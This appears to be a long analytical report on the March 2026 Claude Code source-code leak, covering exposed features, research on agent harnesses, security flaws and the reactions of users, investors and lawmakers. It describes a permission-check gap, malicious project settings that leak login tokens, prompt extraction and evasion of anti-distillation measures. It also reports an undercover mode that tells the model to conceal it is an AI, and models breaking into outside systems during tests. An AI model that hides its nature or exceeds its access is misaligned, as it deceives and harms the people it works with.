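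Many of RAND's recommendations would reduce contact with the weights. RAND advises developers to keep copies on a few closely monitored systems, let fewer people access the weights, and limit what those people can do. This is feasible because hardly anyone needs to read or copy the weights directly. Servers load them, and staff and customers can use the model without handling the files.

Source code is harder to secure than model weights. Engineers and their agents have to read and change it all day, and customers receive a version of the client on their own machines. It is also small enough for someone to copy out of a company's network without attracting attention. The weights of a leading model are far larger, so limiting how fast data can leave the servers gives the developer time to notice a theft. A thief with enough computing power can run stolen weights at once, whereas leaked client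 code is of little use without a model to connect to.

These reasons apply much less to the code that trains and runs the models. That code may reveal methods that took a company years of research to develop, and an attacker who can alter the server code might gain access to the weights. In the 2024 generative AI supplement to its framework, NIST asks developers to protect both weights and code from unauthorised access. A developer that cannot apply RAND's stricter levels to all its code could still put its training code in a separate repository that fewer people and agents can open.

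## What researchers learned from reading the exposed code

The source map let outsiders read the original code of the program customers already had, along with much of the code that had been left out of it. Anthropic puts some of Claude Code's features behind build flags, which are switches that engineers set before they build a release. If a flag is off, the build tool leaves that feature's code out of the finished program, so customers cannot turn it on.

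Anthropic switches some features on from its servers. The source code shows the conditions under which these features run, but not how Anthropic had set the switches on a given day.

| Feature | Purpose | Active for customers in March 2026? | Disclosed before the leak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent loop, tools, permissions | Carry out the model's requests and ask the user for approval | Yes | In outline, in the user documentation |
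| KAIROS | Let the agent work in the background without a request | No, omitted from the public build | No |
| Undercover mode | Keep Anthropic's internal names out of public projects | No, staff version only | No |
| Frustration detection | Count swearing and complaints | Apparently | None reported |
| Decoy tools | Spoil recordings that a rival might train on | Unclear, depended on a server setting | None reported |
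| Summaries of the model's working text | Same | No, staff only | None reported |
| Client check | Let the server recognise the official program | Probably | None reported |

### The agent's structure

*Dive into Claude Code* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces how the program handles a request to fix a failing test. Claude Code gathers the user's instructions and other relevant text and sends them to the model. The model replies with a request to use a tool, for example to read a file or run a command. The program checks this request against the user's permissions, carries it out and adds the result to the conversation. The cycle repeats until the task is finished.

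The model can't open a file or run a command itself, so the harness still checks its requests even if an attacker has misled it. A rule that forbids an action overrides one that allows it, and the harness prompts the user about anything it doesn't recognise.

Most of the code surrounds this loop. Liu and colleagues cite an outside estimate that only 1.6% of it is "AI decision logic", while the rest handles permissions, memory, error recovery and similar work. Some of the program's behaviour comes from prompts rather than code. Kim (2026), an independent developer who read the source on the day of the leak, found that the feature for directing several agents at once consists of a prompt, with instructions such as "Do not rubber-stamp weak work".

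Customers were already using this machinery, and Anthropic had described much of it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of AI agents published a month before the leak, used Claude Code as its sample entry because it was so well documented. However, the documentation explains how to use the tool, not how it is designed in detail. Anthropic's public repository contained only a "plugin shell" of 279 files, according to *Claude Code Exposed* (2026).

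Programmers had also left internal figures in the source. In a comment dated March 10, 2026, someone recorded 1,279 sessions in which the program had failed at least 50 times in a row to compress a long conversation. These failures wasted about 250,000 requests a day worldwide, and the engineers fixed the problem by making the program stop trying after three failures. Other files referred to a model codenamed Capybara. According to *Inside Claude Code*, the model's eighth version made false or exaggerated claims about 30% of the time, compared with 16.7% for an earlier version. Companies normally keep such figures private, and these are hard to interpret without knowing the test.

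In *Claude Code's Leak*, Ong and Vikati searched the source code for the names of other businesses and found more than 120. Being named in the code can help a firm that sells developer tools. For instance, Claude Code might display the output of that firm's product more neatly than a competitor's.

### KAIROS

KAIROS would let Claude Code run all the time and act on its own initiative. If the user hasn't typed anything, the program regularly prompts the model, which decides whether to act or sleep. *Diving into Claude Code's Source Code Leak*, from Engineer's Codex, paraphrases the prompt as "anything worth doing right now?" The security company Trend Micro reports a 15-second "blocking budget" per cycle, apparently a limit on how long the agent could hold up the user.

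The program also checks whether the user is looking at the terminal, so the agent can act more freely when the user is away and consult more when the user is there. Waking the model costs money each time, and more once the cached conversation expires after five minutes of inactivity, so how long to sleep depends partly on cost. Related code would merge duplicate notes in the agent's memory and remove contradictions at night.

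Readers disagreed about how close KAIROS was to release. Engineer's Codex called it fully built, while Kim found it hard to say how far along it was. Liu and colleagues could not confirm that it was active in any production version. *Inside Claude Code* reports that the flags for several undisclosed features were set to "false" in the published build, so customers almost certainly did not have KAIROS. By August 2026 Anthropic's documentation included guides to running Claude Code in the cloud and coordinating teams of sessions, both listed in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). These features overlap with KAIROS, but they do not show that Anthropic has released it.

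Kim thought that exposing such plans hurt Anthropic more than exposing the code, because the company can rewrite code but can't make its rivals forget what it is working on. In this case, rivals probably learned mainly that Anthropic was pursuing the idea, since OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, already worked in a similar way.

### Undercover mode

When Anthropic's staff use Claude Code on a project outside the company, undercover mode instructs the model not to mention internal codenames, Slack channels or the phrase "Claude Code" in the notes that accompany its changes. Staff can force the mode on but not off. According to a comment in the source, this "guards against model codename leaks".

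Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* describes the mode as if it applied to anyone who used the tool in a public repository. Kim found that the build removes the mode from the version customers receive. Kim's account is more reliable because it is based on the build conditions in the source code.

The stated purpose is reasonable, since one careless note in a public project could reveal an unannounced model. But the instructions also told the model not to mention that it was an AI and to omit the line crediting it as co-author. Kim objected that hiding codenames is different from having an AI "actively pretend to be human". Volunteers who maintain a public project may want to know that a model wrote a change before deciding how closely to check it.

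Customers can also remove the co-author line, using a documented setting. But Anthropic had required its own staff to omit it and, according to *Inside Claude Code*, had not disclosed this requirement.

### Frustration detection

Claude Code checks each user message against a list of swear words and phrases such as "so frustrating" and "this sucks". If it finds a match, it appears to log that the user was unhappy. This method is fast and costs almost nothing, though many readers found it funny that an AI company used simple word matching.

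Kim told Scientific American that Anthropic uses the result only to see whether users become more frustrated from one release to the next, and that it does not change Claude's replies. This is sensible to measure, since Anthropic had trouble recognising the March 2026 complaints about quality.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group, told the magazine that the more pressing question is what a company does with such information later. A company could collect the signal to compare releases and then use it to sort customers. The exposed code is for the program on the user's machine, so it doesn't show what happens to the logs on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

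### Measures against copying

A company can train a model on recorded answers from a rival's model, a practice called distillation. Claude Code makes such recordings less useful by having Anthropic's server add descriptions of nonexistent tools to the system prompt. A model trained on the recordings might then learn to call those tools.

According to Kim, this happens only if four conditions hold: the build flag is on, the customer is using the command-line program, the program connects directly to Anthropic's own service, and Anthropic has switched the measure on from its servers. The source does not show how many sessions met the last condition. A second measure, which applied only to Anthropic's staff, replaces the text the model writes between actions with a summary, so a recording lacks the full reasoning.

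The program can also attach a computed code to each request so that the server can recognise the official client. This helps Anthropic enforce its prices. Some outside tools had let customers use Claude through a subscription, which is cheaper than paying for each request. Ten days before the leak, Anthropic had used legal threats to force one of these tools, OpenCode, to remove this option.

None of these measures would stop a determined rival for long. Kim estimated that anyone serious about distillation could get around the first two after about an hour of reading the source code, and concluded that the real protection was probably legal.

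### Academic studies of agent source code

Researchers want to read harness code because an agent's results depend on both the model and the harness, the program around it. If two agents perform differently, outsiders often can't tell whether the model or the harness caused the difference.

*Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) studied 13 open-source coding agents, each at a fixed version, and tied its claims to particular files and lines. Eleven of the agents combined several basic strategies, such as planning before acting or trying again after a failed test. The number of tools available to the model ranged from none to 37. Rombaut left out Claude Code for methodological rather than ethical reasons, because the study required readable code in a public repository and Anthropic had not published Claude Code's source.

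Liu and colleagues used version 2.1.88, which Anthropic had withdrawn two weeks before their paper appeared. In a footnote they describe the source as "publicly available", acknowledge that Anthropic owns the rights, and say they used no "private, confidential, or unauthorized materials". The source was available, but Anthropic does not seem to have authorised its use, since it had asked GitHub to remove copies.

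The researchers' description of what the program does is better supported than their explanation of why it was designed that way. They rely partly on Anthropic's own publications to trace the design to five human values, including human authority over decisions. The code shows that the program prompts for approval, but not which value the engineers had in mind.

*Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) makes the widest comparison, covering eleven agents, including those of OpenAI, Google and Mistral. The researchers used public code for every agent except Claude Code, for which they used a "circulated" copy of the March source. None of the eleven was built on a general-purpose agent framework such as LangChain, a library of ready-made parts. To search a customer's code, they all used ordinary text search and similar methods rather than embeddings, which are lists of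 numbers that represent meaning.

Barbaste and colleagues call the Claude Code analysis their "weakest link on reproducibility". Others can't download the same source from an official repository, and Claude Code had reached version 2.1.206 by July. That discussion addresses the difficulty of checking results from the leaked copy, but not whether the researchers had permission to use it. They suggest testing their claims against Anthropic's public development kit and the behaviour of the current program.

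Such checks matter because readers of the March source did not always agree. Barbaste and colleagues counted 43 tools, while Liu and colleagues counted up to 54. The gap may come from tools behind flags, which a reader can reasonably include or leave out.

Benchmark scores suggest that a rival could do well on standard tasks without Anthropic's code, though according to Fortune the leak could let one reverse-engineer Claude Code's harness. In spring 2026, a research agent with a harness of about 100 lines had a reported score of at least 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a test based on real software problems, while Claude Code's reported score was 72.7%. The developers ran these tests themselves with different models, so the scores do not show which harness was better. Much of a commercial harness is there for safety, recovery from errors and convenience.

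Barbaste and colleagues also found that by July OpenAI's Codex had copied Claude Code's names for hooks, the points at which users can attach their own scripts. Claude Code's customers need to know those names to use hooks, so the copying is not evidence that OpenAI used the leak.

Some papers mention the leak without using the source code. In *SDAD*, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) relied on press reports for the program's size and main features. They declined to estimate how much of the program AI had written because no one had published an audited study.

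Researchers have reasonable grounds for using the leaked code. Copies were already widespread, Anthropic said they contained no customer data, and the public has an interest in the safety of a program that runs commands on people's computers. But Anthropic had tried to withdraw the code, and a paper that depends on it gives other researchers a reason to keep and share copies. The law does not settle the question. Anthropic's copyright is uncertain, and *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, notes that trade secrecy protects only code that stays secret.

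### Whether secrecy makes the client safer

Customers already had the compressed program, including its prompts, and could also get prompts more easily without a leak. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Code for its system prompt, and it disclosed the text immediately. Anthropic released its design tool, Claude Design, in April 2026. *Claude Design is just a 30,000-character prompt in a trench coat* describes the product's system prompt and 55 tools from a recording of the writer's own session.

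OpenAI, Google and Mistral have all developed coding clients in the open. Kim replied that OpenAI and Google had published only a toolkit, not the full internal workings of a flagship product. That is at least an exaggeration for OpenAI's Codex, because Barbaste and colleagues found about 1.1 million lines in its public source, including its memory system and the sandbox that restricts what commands can do. However, Google has begun replacing its open Gemini client with a closed one, and xAI's coding client is closed too.

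Cryptographers have long held that a system should stay secure even if an enemy knows everything about it except the key. Claude Code's permission rules should meet this standard, because they protect customers only if they work against someone who has studied them. The decoy tools, however, work best on a rival who doesn't know about them. The leak therefore probably weakened Anthropic's commercial defences more than its customers' security.

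Readable source code still helps attackers find gaps in a program's protections faster. Liu and colleagues describe one such gap in Claude Code. Users can forbid particular commands, and the program normally checks each part of a longer command against those rules. In some cases it instead shows a single general request for approval, because checking every part had made it freeze. An attacker might discover this by trial and error, but the source shows both the gap and the reason for it. The user still has to approve the command, but Anthropic found that users approve 93% of such requests, so this protection is weak.

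AI speeds up the search for flaws because a model can read far more code in a day than a person can. The Hacktron break-in at OpenAI began with a flaw that Claude had found. But models can also help people understand compressed code, which makes having the original less of an advantage.

In February 2026, the month before the leak, the security firm Check Point disclosed a flaw in Claude Code that could expose a customer's login token, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The leak therefore did not reveal the flaw, which is listed in a public catalogue as CVE-2026-21852. An attacker could put a settings file in a project that made Claude Code send its requests, including the token, to the attacker's server before the user saw any warning. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.0.65, which came before the leaked version, 2.1.88.

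Check Point disclosed a more serious flaw, CVE-2025-59536, at the same time. It let a malicious project run commands when Claude Code started, before the user could say whether they trusted the project. Anthropic had fixed the flaw in version 1.0.111.

Liu and colleagues attribute both flaws to the program loading a project's settings and extensions at startup before asking whether the user trusted the project. The exposed source helped them explain the flaws, which were already public. Check Point had found both without the March source, so keeping the client closed had not stopped skilled outsiders from finding serious problems.

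Closed code also makes it harder for people with good intentions to look for flaws. Since the leak, anyone willing to use an unauthorised copy can study version 2.1.88, although the copy becomes less useful with every release. Researchers who study only published code, as Rombaut did, still have to exclude Claude Code.

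## How developers, customers, investors and lawmakers reacted

Few Claude Code users are likely to have read the 512,000 lines of exposed source code, so most had to judge the leak from press reports, Anthropic's short statement and one another's posts. What people said in the first few days is easy to find, but it is harder to tell whether they came to depend less on Anthropic, because that shows only in what they later used, bought and signed.

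### Developers

The X post announcing the leak drew more than 30 million views, Ghaffary and Anderson reported in *Anthropic accidentally exposes system behind Claude Code*, and thousands of people wrote about what they had found in the code. Many seem to have been more curious than alarmed. NDTV's *2026 Just Got Crazy* described developers sharing the code enthusiastically and "calling it a valuable learning resource rather than a crisis". They also used it in AI-assisted rewrites, which, according to *Vibe Coding*, persisted on decentralised platforms outside US jurisdiction. The developers who copied the code presumably thought it was well made, but they may still have thought Anthropic was careless.

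Many developers were still using Claude Code five months after the leak. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026 and found that 79% used Claude Code, more than any other agent. Since 91% of the sample used at least two agents, most Claude Code users could have dropped it without much trouble. The survey can't show how many stopped using it, because it has no comparable figure from before the leak and excluded anyone who had given up agents.

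Wu and colleagues also asked the developers whether they knew of any security or privacy incident, or any worrying practice, involving agents. Of the 201 who answered, 147 (73%) said they did. The question covered problems as varied as passwords in agent-written code, so the figure does not measure how many had heard about the Claude Code leak.

In this survey, developers who knew of an incident or worrying practice reported supervising their agents less closely than those who knew of none. The researchers asked how often developers approved seven types of agent action, such as reading sensitive files or connecting to the internet, without close review. Among those who knew of an incident or worrying practice, 70% (103 of 147) often did so for at least one type, compared with 43% (20 of 46) of those who knew of none.

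Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more requests. They also adjusted for recruitment method. The odds ratio fell only slightly, to 2.76. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.32 to 5.78, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

This doesn't mean that learning about incidents makes people careless. Carelessness could instead explain why they know about incidents, since a developer who approves requests without checking them is more likely to suffer one. Confident developers may also follow the news more closely and give their agents more freedom. The answers are self-reported, and 64% of those who named their country lived in the United States. The researchers discarded 380 of the 583 submissions, mostly because people had finished too quickly. Even so, the result is a good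 reason not to assume that customers who read about a leak will check the product more carefully.

Similarly, although 68% of the developers were very or extremely concerned that agents would leak secrets, only 20% logged or audited what their agents did. Developers who were more concerned were more likely to have some privacy habits, such as removing sensitive details from prompts, but they were no more likely to use safeguards.

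Careless approval does not necessarily show trust either. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. They warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference. How closely people checked an agent depended on time pressure and the importance of the task as well as on trust.

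Their interviews also suggest why the leak may have had little effect on use. Practitioners understood agents mainly through what they could see, such as outputs, changed files and logs, and were unsure what happened to their data. A packaging mistake doesn't change what developers see while working, but anyone who used Claude Code could see the decline in its quality that began the same month.

### Where trust in coding tools comes from

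*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) cites older research in which developers based their trust in code generators on perceived ability, integrity and benevolence, the three qualities in Mayer and colleagues' model. It also argues that trust stays high even though developers have little evidence of how well the tools handle security.

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *It would work for me too*, interviewed 17 developers and found that they relied on experiences shared in online communities to make sense of AI tools. If that still holds, a leak should harm trust less if developers in those communities see it as a free engineering lesson than if they see it as a betrayal. The interviews took place before agents such as Claude Code existed, when the tools mostly suggested code for a person to accept or reject.

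For *Security Concerns in Generative AI Coding Assistants* (2026), Díaz Ferreyra, Gurupathi and colleagues collected 14,253 comments about GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, from Stack Overflow, Reddit and Hacker News. After filtering by keyword and checking by hand, they kept 383 that voiced a concern about security, privacy or trust. The four areas of concern were the exposure of training data, insecure suggestions, unclear licensing, and eroding trust combined with overdependence. A vendor's failure to keep its own source code private was not among them. The comments date from June 2021 to March 2025, before the leak, so they show what already worried developers but not how they reacted to it.

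Paying for a tool does not seem to make developers trust it more. For *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 159 developers, some of whom used the free version of Google's Gemini and some the paid one. Trust did not differ significantly between the two groups, although an earlier study had found that consumers expect paid apps to protect them better than free ones.

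### Customers

*Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) summarises a study based on Reddit posts and interviews with 27 software professionals. It found that organisations' main concerns about coding assistants were privacy and data leakage, not the security of the generated code. Anthropic's assurance that the leak involved no sensitive customer data therefore addressed what was probably corporate buyers' main concern.

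The exposed source raised further questions about user data. CPO Magazine's *Taking Stock of the Anthropic Source Code Leak* reported that early reviews of the code suggested Claude Code by default sends Anthropic email addresses and identifiers for the user, session and organisation. It also uploads every file it reads, which is necessary because the model runs on Anthropic's servers. The retention period is a more reasonable concern, since the magazine reported that Anthropic keeps files for at least 30 days in general, and up to five years if the user has agreed to share data for training.

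CPO Magazine wrote that the company had "likely suffered serious damage" but named no customer that had left. The cancellations that Fortune reported in April followed the decline in quality, not the leak. Companies rarely announce why they drop a supplier, so a few customers may have left over the leak without saying so.

There is also little evidence that buyers asked for tougher terms because of the leak. IANS advised corporate security teams to make release governance, controls on developers' machines and AI supply-chain risk top priorities, but nobody has published figures on how many firms followed that advice.

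Anthropic changed what it offered large customers in September 2026, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*. The new system combines automated monitoring for misuse with zero data retention, which directly addresses the worry about data because the company does not keep a customer's prompts and answers. However, Anthropic announced the system alongside its response to later incidents, in which its models had broken into outside systems during tests, so the change is not evidence that the company was reacting to the March leaks.

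Revenue is easier to follow, and it rose steeply.

| Measure | Before the leak | After the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly revenue | $4.8 billion (January to March 2026) | About $11.6 billion (April to June); $16.8 billion (July to September) |
| Annualised revenue | About $14 billion (February) | $47 billion (late May) |
| Valuation | $380 billion (February) | $965 billion (late May) |

The first quarter ended on March 31, the day the leak became known, so the later quarterly figures cover the period after it. The first-quarter figure comes from Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* and the third-quarter figure from *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The latter also puts third-quarter growth at 45% over three months, which implies about $11.6 billion for the second quarter. The annualised figures, which project recent sales over a full year, come from Particle News.

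Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, which rules out a mass departure of customers. It doesn't rule out a smaller loss, because nobody knows how fast the company would have grown without the leak. A 3% loss, for example, would mean that revenue was $11.6 billion instead of about $12 billion, and no outsider could have spotted the difference.

Anthropic was also short of computing power in this period, according to Particle News. A company with more demand than it can serve may sell a lost customer's capacity to someone else, so its revenue would not show the loss.

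Customers may also stay for reasons other than trust. PitchBook (2026), which analyses companies for investors, argued that Anthropic keeps its business customers through contracts, whereas consumer AI companies depend on people's habits. It put net revenue retention at 140%, meaning that revenue from existing customers had grown 40%, even after subtracting those who left. Claude Code is also built into customers' automated systems for testing and releasing software, so replacing it takes work. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, such customers are cooperating with the company, whether or not they trust it.

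Events unrelated to the leak probably mattered more. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose. CPO Magazine reported that Claude's popularity rose because of that refusal, and the Claude app reached the top of Apple's list of free downloads. Some people may have thought better of Anthropic's integrity because of the dispute, and spent more even though the leak made them think less of its competence.

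The slower growth in the third quarter is just as hard to interpret. Mowshowitz attributed it to disappointing models, strong competition from OpenAI and concerns about data retention, and mentioned claims that summer is a weak season. These explanations are plausible and have little to do with source code.

### Investors

Anthropic was still privately held when the code leaked, so it had no public share price to show how investors reacted. DigitalToday, a Korean technology news site, reported speculation that the repeated incidents could be seen as a risk if the company sought to go public. It named the security of Anthropic's npm releases and the need to restore business customers' trust as points to watch.

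Investors then put $65 billion into Anthropic in late May. The deal valued the company at about two and a half times as much as in February, and on June 1 it announced that it had filed confidentially for a listing, as O'Brien (2026) reported. Any concern these investors had about the leak did not stop them from investing. They were paying for a share of future profits, which depend far more on the models and computing power than on the secrecy of one client program, so an investor could think the company careless and still expect it to make a lot of money.

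The public version of the filing, from October 26, devotes about 94 of its roughly 300 pages to risks, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Anthropic warned that its models write a "large and growing share" of its code, and that misaligned behaviour by those models could "introduce vulnerabilities into our systems". It also warned that it could lose sight of its own operations as it relies more on Claude for engineering. The filing is more cautious about AI-written code than Cherny was on stage in June.

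Anthropic also warned investors that some customers could delay or forgo purchases, or demand extra protection in their contracts. It attributed this risk to its dispute with the Pentagon, which had designated the company a supply-chain risk. A leak might cause the same reactions, so if customers did ask for tougher terms in 2026, it would be very hard to tell whether the designation or the leaks had prompted them.

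Companies write risk factors partly to protect themselves from lawsuits by shareholders who might claim they weren't warned. A warning is therefore weak evidence that the company expects the problem to occur, and even weaker evidence that investors care about it.

Investors who did care would have limited means to act on it. Anthropic said on the cover of the filing that one special share, held by a company owned by the seven co-founders, would carry 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. An independent trust would generally choose most of the board. New shareholders could sell their shares after a security failure, or sue if the prospectus had misled them, but they could not vote the directors out. They would still be a forum by Bovens's definition, but they would have fewer sanctions available than shareholders of an ordinary company.

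### Representative Gottheimer's letter

Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on April 2, 2026, two days after the leak became public. Axios' *Gottheimer presses Anthropic on source code leaks* reported that he wanted the company to explain the leaks and why it had rolled back certain internal safety protocols. He also asked about Claude's capabilities, the risk of malicious use and how vulnerable the company was to further outside attacks.

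Gottheimer called Claude a critical part of US national security operations and wrote that "if it is replicated, we sacrifice the competitive edge". He urged Anthropic to do everything it could to prevent distillation by Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, and feared that attackers would use the upcoming Mythos model. But he opened the letter by supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon and criticising the administration for blocking Claude from government contracts.

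Gottheimer's argument applies only partly to this leak. Nobody can replicate Claude from Claude Code's source, because the package did not include the model's weights. But the code did reveal Anthropic's fairly weak measures against distillation, so he had some reason to be concerned about that.

Anthropic does not appear to have published a reply to Gottheimer's letter. Axios quoted the company's "human error" statement alongside the letter, but a spokesperson had issued it on the Tuesday, before Gottheimer wrote. A May press release from his office, *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns*, concerns a different request, though it could easily be mistaken for evidence of a reply. Organisations in Project Glasswing, which gave selected partners early access to Mythos, had signed confidentiality terms that restricted them from sharing what they learned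 about security flaws. Gottheimer had asked Anthropic to drop those restrictions, and he praised it for acting.

The two requests differed in ways that may have affected the outcome. In the Glasswing case, he asked for one specific change that would help other companies defend themselves, and anyone could check whether Anthropic had made it. The April letter asked broad questions, and frank answers might have embarrassed the company or helped attackers.

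Gottheimer could question Anthropic and create bad publicity, but an individual member of Congress cannot force a company to answer. Although committees can issue subpoenas, his party did not control the House. Even a reply may not settle much. Representative Greg Casar received one about later incidents and called it "insufficient" in a letter released by Casar's office (2026).

### Whether a safety-focused company should meet a stricter standard

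Much of the criticism in March and April contrasted the leak with Anthropic's reputation for safety. Axios wrote that the leak deepened questions about security at a company that "sells itself as the safety-first AI lab", and Ghaffary and Anderson made the same point for Bloomberg. Michael Bell, who runs the security company Suzu Labs, told CPO Magazine that Anthropic's operational security came down to "a .npmignore file that nobody checked the second time around".

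There is a serious argument behind the contrast, though some people may draw it only to tease. Anthropic wants governments and the public to believe that it can handle dangerous models responsibly. Outsiders can't inspect most of its precautions, so they have to judge from the ones they can see, and in one week they saw two failures of routine checks. One of the documents Anthropic exposed described the model whose release it was trying to control. The company also benefits from its reputation, which presumably attracts some customers and employees, so it can hardly object if people compare its conduct with its claims.

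A defender of Anthropic could reply that "safety" here mostly refers to how models behave and what people can do with them. Leaking a coding tool's source endangers few people, and developers protect weights with different and much stricter controls than those for npm packages. Mayer and colleagues' model partly supports this reply, since a company may package software badly but still guard its weights well.

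If critics judge each company only by its own promises, a developer that promises nothing can leak code without being inconsistent. Holding the company that talks most about risk to a stricter standard would also encourage the others to keep quiet about it. OpenAI's main code repository was open to outside researchers in July, which was potentially a worse failure than the source map leak, and customers have the same reason to care about it whatever OpenAI says about safety.

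It makes more sense to base the standard on what a company holds and how much harm losing it could do. Developers with equally dangerous models would then owe the public equal care, and their promises would matter mainly as a test of their honesty. By that standard, the source map counts against Anthropic chiefly because the same fault had occurred a year earlier. The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview in April was a more serious failure because it involved a model that Anthropic itself considered dangerous.

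## What experiments and share-price studies show about lost trust

What a company can say to regain trust after a leak also depends on whether people blame carelessness or dishonesty. Psychologists have studied this by presenting people with an invented failure, varying the response to it, and asking how much they would rely on whoever was to blame. Financial economists have measured how much a company's shares fall when the public learns of a breach. Both methods are better than customer surveys at isolating causes, but hardly any of the studies deal with leaked source code.

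### Apology and denial

*Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) reported two influential experiments on whether it is better to respond to an accusation with an apology or a denial. In the first, 200 students played a manager hiring a senior tax accountant. They watched a filmed job interview in which the recruiter said the applicant's last employer had accused her of filing a tax return that understated a client's income. In some versions she was accused of not knowing the tax rules well enough, and in others of doing it on purpose. She then either admitted it and apologised, saying it would not happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics.

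The students rated her competence and integrity, and said how much risk they would take on her, whether they would hire her and how much responsibility they would give her. An apology generally worked better for the mistake, and a denial worked better for the deliberate act. This pattern was statistically significant for integrity, hiring and responsibility, but not for competence or risk.

Kim and colleagues attribute the result to how people interpret evidence about character. Most people think a skilled person can have a bad day, so they give little weight to one poor performance. They also think an honest person would never cheat, so they take a single dishonest act as proof of dishonesty. Someone who apologises for a mistake therefore admits to little and benefits from the promise to do better, while someone who apologises for cheating confirms that they are dishonest.

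In the second experiment, 444 students also read a ruling from the state accountancy board that either cleared the applicant or found her guilty. The pattern held even though the students now knew the truth. On the whole, they trusted a guilty applicant less if she had denied the accusation. But when she was guilty of the deliberate act, on most measures they trusted her about as much if she had denied it as if she had admitted it. Kim and colleagues thought this so irrational that they advised managers to create stronger incentives for honesty.

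Neither experiment found that matching the response to the failure changed how competent the applicant seemed. In the first experiment, matching affected hiring through her perceived integrity. If the same is true of companies, an AI developer that admits to a packaging mistake may convince customers that it is honest about its packaging, but not that it packages software competently.

Trust also recovered only partly. A separate group of 71 students rated their trust before and straight after hearing the accusation. Ratings given after an apology or a denial were well above this group's second ratings, but generally still below its first.

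The participants were students judging a stranger from a short video. A customer who has used Claude Code every day for a year has far more evidence to judge by. Longer experience may also change whether an admission or a denial works better. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which an admission restored cooperation better than a denial after a few dealings, but a denial did better after many.

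### Silence, excuses and breaking the news first

Companies often say nothing, at least for a while. *Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007) compared silence with apology and denial in two laboratory experiments with participants from two countries. The results supported the researchers' prediction that silence combines the drawbacks of the other two responses, because it leaves the suspicion of guilt in place and offers no promise of improvement. Silence is therefore a poor response to either kind of failure.

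Researchers have also tested responses by organisations, with less clear results. In an experiment with 368 participants, Brühl, Basel and Kury, in *Communication after an integrity-based trust violation*, compared an apology, an excuse and a refusal after an organisation's ethical failure. They called the apology "a double-edged sword" because it restored trust better in one respect, as people found it more credible, but did worse in another, apparently because it made the organisation look more responsible for the failure. *An Empirical Examination Of Organisational Trust Recovery* looks at how six possible responses affect customers and again identifies apology and denial as the most effective.

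The wording and medium of an apology may matter too. According to a summary of earlier research by Rhodes, Clarke and Yamaguchi, people find an apology more sincere if it mentions changes in procedure. Three experiments reported in *Verbal or Written?* (2022) suggest that a written apology works better after a failure of integrity and a spoken one after a failure of competence. A packaging error is a failure of competence, so a spoken apology might work better than a press statement, but one set of experiments is too little evidence to plan a company's response around.

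Fuoli and colleagues note that specialists in crisis communication have generally regarded apology as the best way to restore a company's image, a view that the experiments on denial call into question. The field's best-known theory, Timothy Coombs's situational crisis communication theory, is more selective. Under this theory, the more responsibility people assign to an organisation for a crisis, the more it should do to make amends. Coombs sorts crises into those in which the organisation is itself a victim, for instance of a natural disaster or sabotage, those that are accidents, and those that the organisation could have prevented. People assign more responsibility to an organisation that has had the same kind of crisis before.

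Coombs puts accidents caused by technical error in the second group and those caused by human error in the third. Under this theory, admitting human error is therefore fairly damaging, because people assume that somebody could have been more careful. A company that wanted to minimise blame would do better to point to a faulty tool, as Anthropic partly did after the exposure of its website files. Cherny, by contrast, rejected the idea that a bug in Bun had caused the source code leak.

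Being the first to report its own bad news also helps a company. In an experiment published in 2005, the communication researchers Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen found that people rated a company as more credible when it disclosed its own crisis than when they first heard about it from someone else. Lawyers call this tactic "stealing thunder", and earlier experiments with mock juries had shown that it can work in court.

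OpenAI gave up this advantage in 2023 by keeping the forum intrusion secret until the press found out, but had it in May 2026, when it published its own account of the TanStack infection. Anthropic could hardly have been first in March, since it apparently learned of both exposures from outsiders. It could still have been the first to explain in detail how the source map got into the package, but it left that to bloggers and security vendors.

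### "Human error" as an explanation

In every version of Kim and colleagues' experiments, the applicant had filed the same tax return, but the alleged reason varied, and the most effective response depended on that reason. A company that describes a leak as human error is presenting it as a failure of competence, the kind of failure for which admitting fault helps most. Anthropic did this and also denied that the event was a security breach, which would have been worse. The experiments suggest that this combination works well as long as people accept both the admission and the denial.

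The similar leak in 2025 makes the first half harder to accept. Kim and colleagues did not test repeated failures, but their reasoning suggests that each repetition makes bad luck less plausible, and that a customer may eventually conclude that the company knew about the weakness and did not care enough to fix it. The customer would then doubt the company's integrity or goodwill as well as its competence.

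The contents of the leak raised a separate problem, because somebody at Anthropic had deliberately written instructions telling the model not to mention that it was an AI when staff used it on public projects. "Human error" explains how outsiders came to see those instructions but not why they existed, and readers who disliked them were questioning the company's integrity. Anthropic could have defended the feature or apologised for it. When Scientific American asked about another undisclosed feature, which detects frustration, the company did not respond. Ferrin and colleagues' results suggest that not responding was a mistake.

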